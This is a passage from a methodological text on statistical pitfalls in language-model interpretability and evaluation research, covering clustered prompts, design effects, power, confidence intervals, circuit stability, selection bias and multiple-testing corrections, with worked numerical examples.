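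Repeated completions of one prompt show how much the model's random sampling matters on that prompt, but they provide no information about other prompts. Jung and colleagues' p-values, for example, apply only to stories written in response to their single prompt, and using more random seeds would not change that. If the model always picks its most probable token, the completions are identical, so repeats add no information.

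Bootstrap resamples contain no new data. In the invented example, the target's mean effect on 8 prompts was 0.70 nats, with a t of 4.31. If the researcher drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from those 8 effects, their means would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is already an estimate of the standard error. Someone who mistook the 1,000 means for 1,000 observations would divide 0.15 by √1000 and get a t of about 146.

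Researchers in other fields identified this problem decades ago. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised studies of language that tested whether a result would hold for new participants but not for new words. An apparent difference between two kinds of noun could come from the few nouns the experimenter happened to pick. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named a related mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). An experimenter would make this mistake by treating one pond, leaving another untreated, and counting twenty water samples from each as twenty independent observations.

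Miller's 2024 paper on error bars applied the same idea to language model evaluations, where several questions often concern one passage of text. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related scores within a group. For yes-or-no scores, the formula amounts to

√(R₁² + R₂² + … + R_T²) / N

where N is the number of questions, T is the number of passages and R_t is the sum of the deviations from the overall mean for the questions about passage t. If a passage is easy, most of its deviations are positive, so they add up instead of cancelling and the standard error grows. With a single passage, however, the deviations always add up to zero, and so does the standard error. The formula therefore can't help a researcher whose prompts all come from one template.

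### The design effect

Suppose a researcher has n prompts with m completions each, and ρ is the share of the total variance σ² that lies between prompts. This share is also the correlation between two completions of the same prompt. The mean of one prompt's completions has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m, because more completions average out only the variation within the prompt. The mean over all prompts therefore has variance

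(σ²/nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance that nm independent observations would give. The second is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to measure how much sampling in clusters increases the variance.

With 8 prompts, 20 completions each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 160 completions therefore carry about as much information as 160/10.5, or about 15, independent observations. Doubling the completions per prompt would barely increase this number, because it can't exceed n/ρ = 8/0.5 = 16. Adding eight new prompts with 20 completions each would double the number of independent observations.

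A test that treated all 160 completions as independent would use a standard error that is too small by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. If the intervention had no effect on average, the test would still give a significant result at the 5% level about 54% of the time. The simplest fix is to average the completions for each prompt and run the test on the 8 averages, with 7 degrees of freedom. The extra completions still help because they make each average more precise.

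For an ablation study, ρ should describe the effects rather than the raw scores. Two prompts from an easy template may both have high scores, but subtracting each prompt's score with ablation from its score without ablation removes much of this similarity. Researchers rarely report whether the effects themselves are similar within a template.

The correlation between raw scores can be very high. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by changing the names and numbers in templates of school arithmetic problems. The template accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success between problems. Qiu then drew 100 problems at a time, from many templates or from few, and recorded how much the model's score varied between draws. The table also gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained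 the true score, for a method that ignores templates and for one that resamples whole templates:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score, in percentage points | Coverage when ignoring templates | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

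The intervals that ignored templates were about equally wide in every row, so the researcher could not have seen the problem from the output. Resampling whole templates worked much better, but ten templates were too few even for that method.

The design effect predicts these results fairly well. With a ρ of 0.74, ten problems per template should make the standard deviation 2.77 times as large as for independent problems. The measured ratio was about 3.5. Most of the gap arose because 100 separate templates were a large share of those available, so the scores in the first row varied less than scores from independent draws would. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the measured ratio on templates not used for the prediction was 3.52.

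Even a small ρ matters when the clusters are large. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variance in a typical system's results. But 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, resampling whole repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample.

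A researcher with few templates can borrow an estimate of ρ from earlier data. Multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the estimated design effect brought its coverage on GSM-Symbolic to between 93% and 98%. However, the earlier data have to be separate from the new data, and related questions can be hard to spot. The 250 templates came from 100 original questions. When Qiu first split the templates into two groups, about 30 questions in the smaller group also appeared in the larger one in an easier or harder version.

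A grouping can explain variance without being a problem. Qiu also grouped the problems of another mathematics benchmark by subject and difficulty, which gave a ρ of 0.40. Intervals that ignored the groups covered the true score 99% of the time when the mix of groups was fixed, but did badly when each draw came from a different mix. In an ablation study, the researcher can therefore treat the templates as fixed if the claim concerns only those templates, because a repetition would use the same ones. If the claim concerns a task that people could phrase in other ways, the templates are a sample, and their number limits the evidence.

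### Resampled correlations in the value entanglement study

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho and colleagues tested whether language models confuse moral value with grammatical correctness and with price. For grammar, they described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, in four versions each with increasing numbers of errors, making 68 sentences. They measured the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, with and without a direction removed.

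To estimate noise, the researchers drew 34 trials at a time, 1,000 times over. They then compared the correlations before and after the intervention with a one-sample t-test. The paper doesn't give the test's sample size, but a one-sample t-test needs more than one value, so the sample was most likely the 1,000 resampled correlations. If so, each resample counted as one observation, and the researchers could have made the p-value as small as they liked by resampling more often.

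If the true correlation is 0.92, the 68 sentences are independent, and each repeat uses a random half of them, the correlations from the repeats would have a standard deviation of about 0.019. This is also the standard error of the correlation over all 68 sentences. If the t-test divides it by √1000, its standard error is 0.0006. A change of 0.002 in the correlation, about a tenth of the real standard error, would then give a t of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001.

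The 68 sentences are not independent either. People gave three versions of the kidney sentence average moral ratings of 9.05, 9.53 and 8.66 on a scale from −10 to 10, so changes in spelling and grammar hardly affected their moral judgement. For moral ratings, the set is closer to 17 observations than to 68, so the standard error of a correlation of 0.92 could be as large as 0.04.

Cho and colleagues made the comparison with their control task using a permutation test, which shuffles labels to estimate what chance would produce. If that test shuffled the 1,000 repeats, it had the same fault. The paper refers to "all three tests" but describes only these two.

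The largest effects would probably survive a better analysis. After the standard transformation that makes correlations roughly normal, the fall from 0.92 to 0.68 for moral ratings is about 4.3 standard errors for 68 independent sentences and 2.0 for 17. Removing the morality direction also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer. That increase is about 2.4 standard errors for 68 independent sentences, too small to be significant after correcting for tests on every layer. These figures are rough. They treat the correlations before and after removal as unrelated, but both come from the same sentences, so the real standard errors may be smaller. For layers with small changes, the markers of significance are weak evidence of an effect.

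Resampling is still a sound way to compare two correlations if the researcher keeps the four versions of each action together. The researcher would then use the middle 95% of the differences between the correlations as the confidence interval, without dividing by the number of resamples.

### How large an effect a few prompts can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result if there is a real effect of a certain size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a paired t-test at the 5% level, power depends on the number of prompts and on the true mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The smallest difference that the test detects with 80% power is:

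| Independent prompts | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.20 |

Once there are more than about twenty prompts, halving the detectable difference takes about four times as many. In the invented example, the differences between the target and the average control had a standard deviation of 0.366 nats, so 8 prompts were enough to detect a true difference of about 0.4 nats. If the true difference had been half the 0.45 nats the researcher observed, the test would have missed it about two times out of three.

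Yes-or-no outcomes need more prompts because each one carries less information. Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 40% of prompts under one condition and 60% under another. To detect this difference with 80% power, a researcher needs nearly 100 prompts per condition if the two conditions use different prompts. Using the same prompts for both helps when most outcomes don't change. If the outcome changes in one direction on 25% of prompts and in the other direction on 5%, about 57 prompts are enough.

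A behaviour that never occurs in a small sample can still be fairly common. If a behaviour does not occur in 20 independent trials after an intervention, its true rate could still be nearly 14%, because a behaviour with that rate would be absent from 20 trials about 5% of the time. Ruling out a true rate of 5% by the same standard takes 59 trials without any cases.

With very few prompts, some tests can't give a significant result. A sign-flip test, like the Wilcoxon test, compares the observed result with the results that every possible pattern of signs would give. Five prompts allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns. The result is most extreme when all five differences have the same sign, which happens in two of the 32 patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Reaching 0.05 requires at least six prompts.

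A t-test can give a p-value below this limit, but only under a stronger assumption. If five prompts gave differences of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the t-test's p-value would be about 0.0001, compared with 0.0625. The lower value depends on assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution far into its tails, and five observations are too few to check that.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

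Low power raises the risk of missing real effects and also distorts the effects that researchers do find, as Andrew Gelman and John Carlin explain in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). An underpowered study reaches significance only when chance makes the estimate unusually large. If researchers report or pursue only the significant results, they will mostly see overestimates.

The invented example had a standard error of 0.13 nats for the difference between the target and the average control. For simplicity, suppose the researcher knows this standard error exactly and the true difference is also 0.13 nats. The result is significant only if the estimate is at least 1.96 × 0.13, or about 0.25 nats. This happens in about 17% of experiments, and in nearly all of them the estimate is at least twice the true value. The average significant estimate is about 2.5 times the true value.

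The distortion gets worse as the true effect shrinks. If the true difference were about 0.03 nats, a quarter of the standard error, the average significant estimate would be about nine times too large. About one significant result in four would have the wrong sign, so the researcher would conclude that the target did less damage than the controls when it really did slightly more. In a study with 80% power, significant estimates are only about 13% too large on average.

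Researchers cannot detect this exaggeration from the p-value, because an exaggerated estimate and an accurate one can have the same p-value. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend estimating a plausible effect from outside evidence, such as earlier studies, and working out what results a study of this size would tend to produce if that were the true effect. Using the observed effect instead would be circular. A researcher who planned a repetition around an exaggerated effect would also choose too few prompts, so the repetition would probably fail even if the effect were real.

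### Confidence intervals from small samples

A confidence interval should make the weakness of a small sample visible, but common methods make it too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations is close to normal. For accuracy, this gives the familiar formula

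p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

where p̂ is the share of correct answers on N questions. They simulated thousands of evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short.

The formula fails when the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong, because the interval then has zero width. This is common in small samples. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will answer all of 20 independent questions correctly about 36% of the time, and the interval then runs from 100% to 100%. If the model gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

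Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that a test would not reject when the standard error is calculated from the accuracy being tested instead of the observed one. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For no correct answers out of 20, both methods put the upper limit at about 16%.

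When questions were clustered, both the ordinary formula and Miller's clustered version gave poor coverage in small samples. The clustered formula estimates the variation between clusters, so it needs many clusters, and adding questions to each one helps little.

For numerical effects, the t-test accounts for a small sample, but the usual bootstrap interval does not. In the invented example, the t-based interval for the target's mean effect ran from 0.32 to 1.08 nats. A bootstrap interval would run from about 0.40 to 1.00, roughly a fifth narrower. The bootstrap slightly underestimates scatter when the sample is small, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

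The 15-item minimum in Arawjo's software is partly a judgement, based on simulations in which it was hard to limit false positives at that size without losing power. In a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### How circuits change with the prompts

Researchers looking for a circuit use their prompts to estimate the effects of thousands of connections and decide which ones matter. Small changes in the estimates can change that decision. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured how much the effect of altering one connection in GPT-2 small varies between prompts. They ran the actual intervention for every connection and prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect.

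That variation is small if the goal is to show that a single connection matters. If the mean effect is twice the standard deviation, five prompts will nearly always give a significant result. But to save computing time, researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes. With the basic version of this method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Researchers then have to rank all the connections and keep the top ones, and the order of those near the cut-off can easily change.

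Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They ran the search repeatedly in three models, on resampled prompts, newly generated prompts and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model:

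| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The average circuit in their study falls far short of that.

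Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did, which is odd. This may be partly because the table's rows cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for one of their three tasks, subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The table is therefore weak evidence that circuits survive rephrasing.

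Subject-verb agreement is also where Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found the clearest dependence on wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they took 1,000 prompts from several templates for the same task and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Templates also affected the circuits in the two other tasks the researchers tested, and in a second model.

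These results can be compatible with the higher overlap under paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues averaged each connection's score over a data set before choosing the circuit, which hides differences between prompts. The average is misleading if the model uses different components for different wordings. For example, a head with an effect of 1.0 nats in one template and zero in another has an average effect of 0.5 nats, which is wrong for both templates.

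An intervention based on one prompt can even have the opposite effect on another. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt that should make plural verbs more likely, but using it on a different prompt made singular verbs more likely. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers every phrasing of a task, because the possible templates are endless. Their evidence more directly supports the weaker claim that a circuit found on a few templates may not apply to the next one. How often this happens is still unclear, because they tested small models on simple grammatical and numerical tasks.

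Some of the instability comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues drew separate sets of 1,000 prompts from a single template and found that circuits from an improved way of scoring connections overlapped across sets at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more. Better scoring or more prompts can reduce this variation, but neither helps with templates the researcher never tried.

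Some apparent variation also comes from how researchers express results. A common measure divides the change that a circuit produces by the change in the full model. One prompt in the study had an error of 20 on this measure, where 0 is perfect and most prompts scored close to it. Such extreme values typically occurred when the full model's change was almost zero, because dividing by it magnified a small discrepancy. If this prompt were one of eight, the average error would be at least 2.5 even if the other seven were perfect. With few prompts, averaging plain differences is safer than averaging ratios.

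### When a few prompts are enough

A few prompts are enough to show a large, consistent effect if they are independent and come from the population that the claim covers. If the true difference is three times the standard deviation between prompts, a t-test on five prompts will detect it more than 99% of the time. Nobody would need hundreds of prompts to believe Srivastav's result, in which steering made nearly all of the output Chinese and random directions made almost none of it Chinese.

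A few prompts can also show that something is possible. In the robot experiment, one clear success that chance can't explain would show that copied activations can transfer a task. Similarly, a single prompt can refute the claim that a head is necessary for every sentence of a certain kind.

Claims about what usually happens need more prompts. If an intervention lowers the score on 8 out of 8 independent prompts, it could still do so on as few as 69% of such prompts, since at that rate all 8 scores would fall about 5% of the time. This matters for steering because a vector that works on average may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts, as Braun reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). In tests on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable where the individual examples used to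 build the vector pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before steering.

However consistent an effect is within one template, this does not show how much it varies between templates. Suppose that the eight prompts in the invented example all came from one template, with a mean effect of 0.70 nats and a standard error of 0.16. Suppose also that the average effect differs between templates with a standard deviation of 0.4. The template in the study and the new one both depart from the overall average, so the uncertainty about the new template's average effect is

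√(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.59

This gives a 95% range from about −0.45 to 1.85 nats, which includes no effect and even an improvement. A thousand more prompts from the first template would remove only the 0.16. The researcher also couldn't calculate this range from the data, because they couldn't estimate the 0.4 from a single template. Using one prompt from each of eight templates would let them estimate it with the same number of runs.

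Generalizing to new models raises the same difficulty. A study of one trained network has one observation of how networks behave, even if it uses thousands of prompts. If an effect appears in all three models in a random sample, the share of models in the sampled population that have it could still be as low as 37%. Researchers usually pick models that are easy to obtain, and these often share an architecture and much of their training data, so three of them may provide less evidence than three models sampled independently. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters than in the smaller GPT-2, so a number of prompts that is enough for one model may be too small for another.

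## Selecting components and testing many of them

Independent prompts and well-chosen controls don't help if the researcher picked the target because of its effect on the same prompts. This often happens when researchers ablate every head in a model, choose the one whose ablation does the most damage, and report a p-value for it from the same data. The p-value is far too small because it is calculated as if the researcher had chosen the head before seeing any results.

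Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any average effect on a task, so each measured mean effect is pure noise. The mean effect of a single head would then lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. But the largest of the 144 is below some value x only if all of them are, which has probability

Φ(x)^144

where Φ(x) is the probability that one normally distributed value is below x. This equals one half at x = 2.59, so the strongest head typically lies about 2.6 standard errors above zero and has a two-sided p-value of about 0.01. With the target's standard error from the invented example, 0.16 nats, ablating it would seem to lower the log-probability of the correct answer by about 0.42 nats. The strongest head would be significant at the 5% level in 97% of such studies. These figures assume that the noise is independent between heads. The maximum is usually a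 little lower in practice, because all heads run on the same prompts and their errors partly move together.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. If true effects vary between heads with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², both normally distributed, a head's true distance from the average head is on average only

τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of the measured distance. With a τ of 0.2 nats and a σ of 0.16, the ratio is 0.61, so a head measured at 0.50 nats above average would really be about 0.30 above it. Four times as many prompts would raise the ratio to 0.86. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this kind of exaggeration in a different setting, where a language model proposes several rewrites of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best on a small set of questions. On separate questions, the gain shrank by about as much as the noise implied.

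### Double dipping in neuroscience

A brain scan measures activity in about 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers often analyse only the voxels that respond in their experiment. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned against double dipping, or using the same data both to select voxels and to test them. They checked all 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 contained such an analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because some distortions were probably small or didn't affect the main claim.

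To show how large the distortion can be, they used scans of people who judged pictures in one of two tasks. They used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then divided the scans into two halves, one for learning the activity patterns and one for testing whether those patterns revealed the task and the type of picture. Accuracy was above 90% for both, but the same analysis was equally accurate on random numbers. Splitting the data did not prevent the distortion, because the selection had already used both halves and had favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree between them. When they selected voxels using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of picture, which was still significant.

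Selection can also bias a comparison between two conditions even when the selected region is truly active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by testing for a difference between A and D, properly corrected for multiple tests, then compared A with B in the same data. This second comparison was falsely significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by choosing heads for their effect on copying prompts, then reusing those prompts to show that the heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic.

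Choosing heads for their average effect on both tasks doesn't necessarily solve this. If there are fewer arithmetic prompts, the estimates of the arithmetic effects are noisier, so the selection favours heads whose arithmetic effects were overestimated by chance.

### Discovery and held-out data

The usual remedy is to split the prompts into discovery data for choosing the component and held-out data used only for testing it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals from the held-out data are then valid, even if the exploration of the discovery data was informal or unplanned.

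Splitting the prompts makes the test less precise, since a test on half of them has a standard error about 41% larger. Statisticians have developed intervals that allow for selection without a split, but *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes that those that remain valid after any selection procedure are wider. Interpretability researchers can often avoid the problem by writing more prompts. They can also use cross-validation, which splits the data several times and tests on a different part each time, but they must repeat the selection for every split. Because different splits may select different heads, the result describes the selection procedure rather than one fixed head.

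Sample splitting matters less when the choice is obvious. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026), which concerns medical studies, points out that if at least 99% of possible samples would lead to the same choice, an ordinary 95% interval still contains the true value at least 94% of the time. A head with a much stronger effect than any other would meet this condition, but the fifth-strongest head in a close ranking would not.

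Prompts from one template need to be all in the selection data or all in the held-out data, or the held-out data will share the quirks that influenced the selection. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They tested one steering direction on 120 items they had not used to compute it, but 45 of these shared a question with an item they had used.

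In their main experiment, they replaced each head's output in turn with its output on the prompt without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many of these switched answers this reversed. They then replaced the outputs of the top eight heads together, on held-out cases. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switches in three models, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. In the Llama model, two of every ten test cases had also been used to select the heads. Even if all of those were reversed, at least 61% of the others were too, so the overlap can't explain the result.

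Some studies need a third set of data because they make choices in two stages. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used 2,000 examples to rank the parts of a model and another 2,000 to choose the smallest circuit whose accuracy was close enough to that of its full model. It used a final set of 1,000 examples only once, after these choices were made. When accuracy was measured against the original model instead, all 96 circuits came within the allowed 5 percentage points on the second set, but only 91 did so on the final set. Choosing the smallest circuit that passes on the second set favours circuits that scored slightly higher there by chance.

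### What to fix before the held-out test

Before looking at any held-out result, the researcher has to fix the component, the layer, the ablation method or steering strength, the behaviour measure, the rule for including prompts, the controls and the statistical test. If any of these can still change afterwards, the held-out data become part of the search.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of how language models explain their answers, set strict rules for choosing the layer and strength of an intervention. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by what its activations represented rather than by where the intervention worked. If an intervention left the model's text unchanged, Eftekharizadeh did not keep raising the strength until it had an effect, because that would have been a search over strengths.

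Filtering prompts can create an apparent effect even when the intervention does nothing. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the unmodified model answers correctly. Suppose a model samples its answers and has a 70% chance of answering each prompt correctly. If the researcher keeps the prompts it got right in one run and reuses those answers as the baseline, the baseline accuracy is 100% by construction. A second run of the unmodified model on those prompts would score about 70%, so even a sham intervention would appear to lower accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The researcher can prevent this by generating new baseline answers after filtering.

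### Giving the controls the same search

Held-out data remove the target's advantage from luck, but the target may still have an unfair advantage if only its settings were tuned. Suppose a researcher tries a steering direction in 12 layers at 6 strengths on the discovery data and keeps the best of the 72 combinations. Testing random directions only at that combination would be unfair because it was chosen for the steering direction. The researcher should instead try each random direction at all 72 combinations on the discovery data, then test it on the held-out data at its own best setting.

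The same applies to the procedure that produces the direction. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions that included a claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, then fitted a direction that tracked which answer the claim named. In one model, changing the activations along this direction affected the model's explanation clearly more than changing them along a geometrically matched random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the information the direction was supposed to carry, which a comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown.

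A researcher with no held-out data can instead account for the selection in the null distribution. To test whether the strongest of 144 heads has any effect, they pick prompts at random, reverse the signs of all 144 effects on those prompts, average each head's effects over all prompts, and record the largest mean. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the maximum tends to be by chance. The strongest head's observed mean effect has to exceed nearly all of these maxima. Reversing the signs for all heads together preserves the correlations between them, but the method assumes that effects would be symmetric around zero if the heads did nothing.

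### Correcting for several tests

Researchers who test several components can also get significant results by chance, even if they chose all the components beforehand. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the 5% level, which produce about three significant results by chance if there are no real effects. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon, which researchers originally used to argue for correcting for multiple tests.

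Suppose a researcher tests six heads and gets the p-values in the table. Five of them are below 0.05. Each correction compares the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with stricter limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
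| 4 | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, six, and uses the result, 0.0083, as the threshold for every p-value. Only the first head passes. Each head without a real effect has at most a 0.0083 chance of passing, so the chance that at least one such head passes is at most 0.05.

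Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with the same limit, 0.05/6. If that head passes, the method compares the next smallest p-value with 0.05/5, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here the first two heads pass and the third fails, because 0.026 is above 0.0125. Like Bonferroni's method, Holm's keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. If k of the heads have no real effect, the limit is still 0.05/k or stricter when the method reaches the first of them, and the chance that any of the k has a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity.

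The Benjamini-Hochberg method gives rank i the limit 0.05 × i/6 and works up from the bottom of the table. The sixth and fifth p-values are above their limits, but the fourth is below its limit, so the first four heads pass. This includes the third, even though its p-value of 0.026 is slightly above its limit of 0.025.

The method finds more effects because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, to 5%. This is an average over repeated studies, so a particular list may contain a larger share. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, while the Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the tests are related. The weaker guarantee is often good enough for choosing heads to study further, but not for a claim about one head.

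*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested three kinds of intervention in six language models and corrected the 18 results with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Fourteen remained significant. The adjusted values imply that the two weakest of these had original p-values of about 0.012 and 0.018, so neither would have passed Holm's method.

### Corrections with few control draws

These corrections require small p-values, which a ranking test can't produce without many controls. Under the Bonferroni correction, testing 144 heads requires at least 2,879 draws for each head, by the earlier rule of 20m − 1 draws for m tests. With that minimum, a head passes only if its effect is larger than that of every draw. Holm's method doesn't reduce the number of draws because it applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value.

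The Benjamini-Hochberg method needs fewer draws if many heads pass. If ten heads each beat all their controls, the limit for the tenth is 0.05 × 10/144, and 287 draws are enough. But the researcher can't know in advance how many heads will beat all their controls.

GPT-2 small has too few single heads to use as controls, so it is better to choose one set of heads using the discovery data and test only that set on the held-out data. Because this is a single test, 19 random sets are enough to make significance possible.

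### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so running thousands of controls for each one is impractical. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested many features together by giving each one a single fake copy, called a knockoff. Enkhbayar looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

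A knockoff has to resemble its original in every way except that it carries no information about the label beyond what the real features already provide. Enkhbayar generated the copies from the feature activations without using the labels. If X is the table of activations, centred on zero, with a row for each sentence and a column for each feature, the table of copies is

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + E

Here, I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, S is a diagonal matrix, and E is random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. This noise makes the copies vary and correlate with one another exactly as the originals do. Each copy has the same covariance with every other original feature as its own original does. Its covariance with its own original is lower than that original's variance by the corresponding diagonal entry of S.

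Enkhbayar then fitted one regression that predicted the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushed unhelpful weights towards zero. Each feature's score was

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

If a feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, it is interchangeable with its copy, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many useless features have scores of t or higher. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

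(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

and selects every feature with a score of at least t. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. This means that at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and one more would have exceeded 0.10.

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% is again an expected share over repeated studies and isn't guaranteed for any particular list. Keeping the expected share within 10% also requires the copies to match the full distribution of the features, not just their covariances. Enkhbayar's copies follow a normal distribution, while a sparse autoencoder feature is often exactly zero. One of the top-ranked features was active on only 5% of inputs, but its copy would almost never be exactly zero. The regression could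 treat the two differently for that reason alone, so the actual false discovery rate may not be 10%. Enkhbayar also used only one random set of copies, and another set could have produced a somewhat different list.

Even with perfect copies, the method tests whether a feature is associated with people's labels, not whether the model uses it. Ablating a feature that accurately tracks sentiment could leave the model's output unchanged. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining the method with interventions. A researcher could treat the 129 features as candidates and ablate them on new sentences.

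### Tests that nobody counts

A correction can only account for the tests that the researcher counts. A researcher who tries every combination of 12 layers, 6 strengths and 3 sets of prompts has run 216 tests, even if the paper describes only the best one. After a Bonferroni correction, a p-value of 0.001 for that test would become 0.216. Researchers can lose count without intending to mislead. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they no longer know which came first.

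Methods that a researcher tries and drops also count. Eftekharizadeh reports two methods that failed during development along with the final one, and treats trying methods until one works as a search whose eventual success is not evidence.

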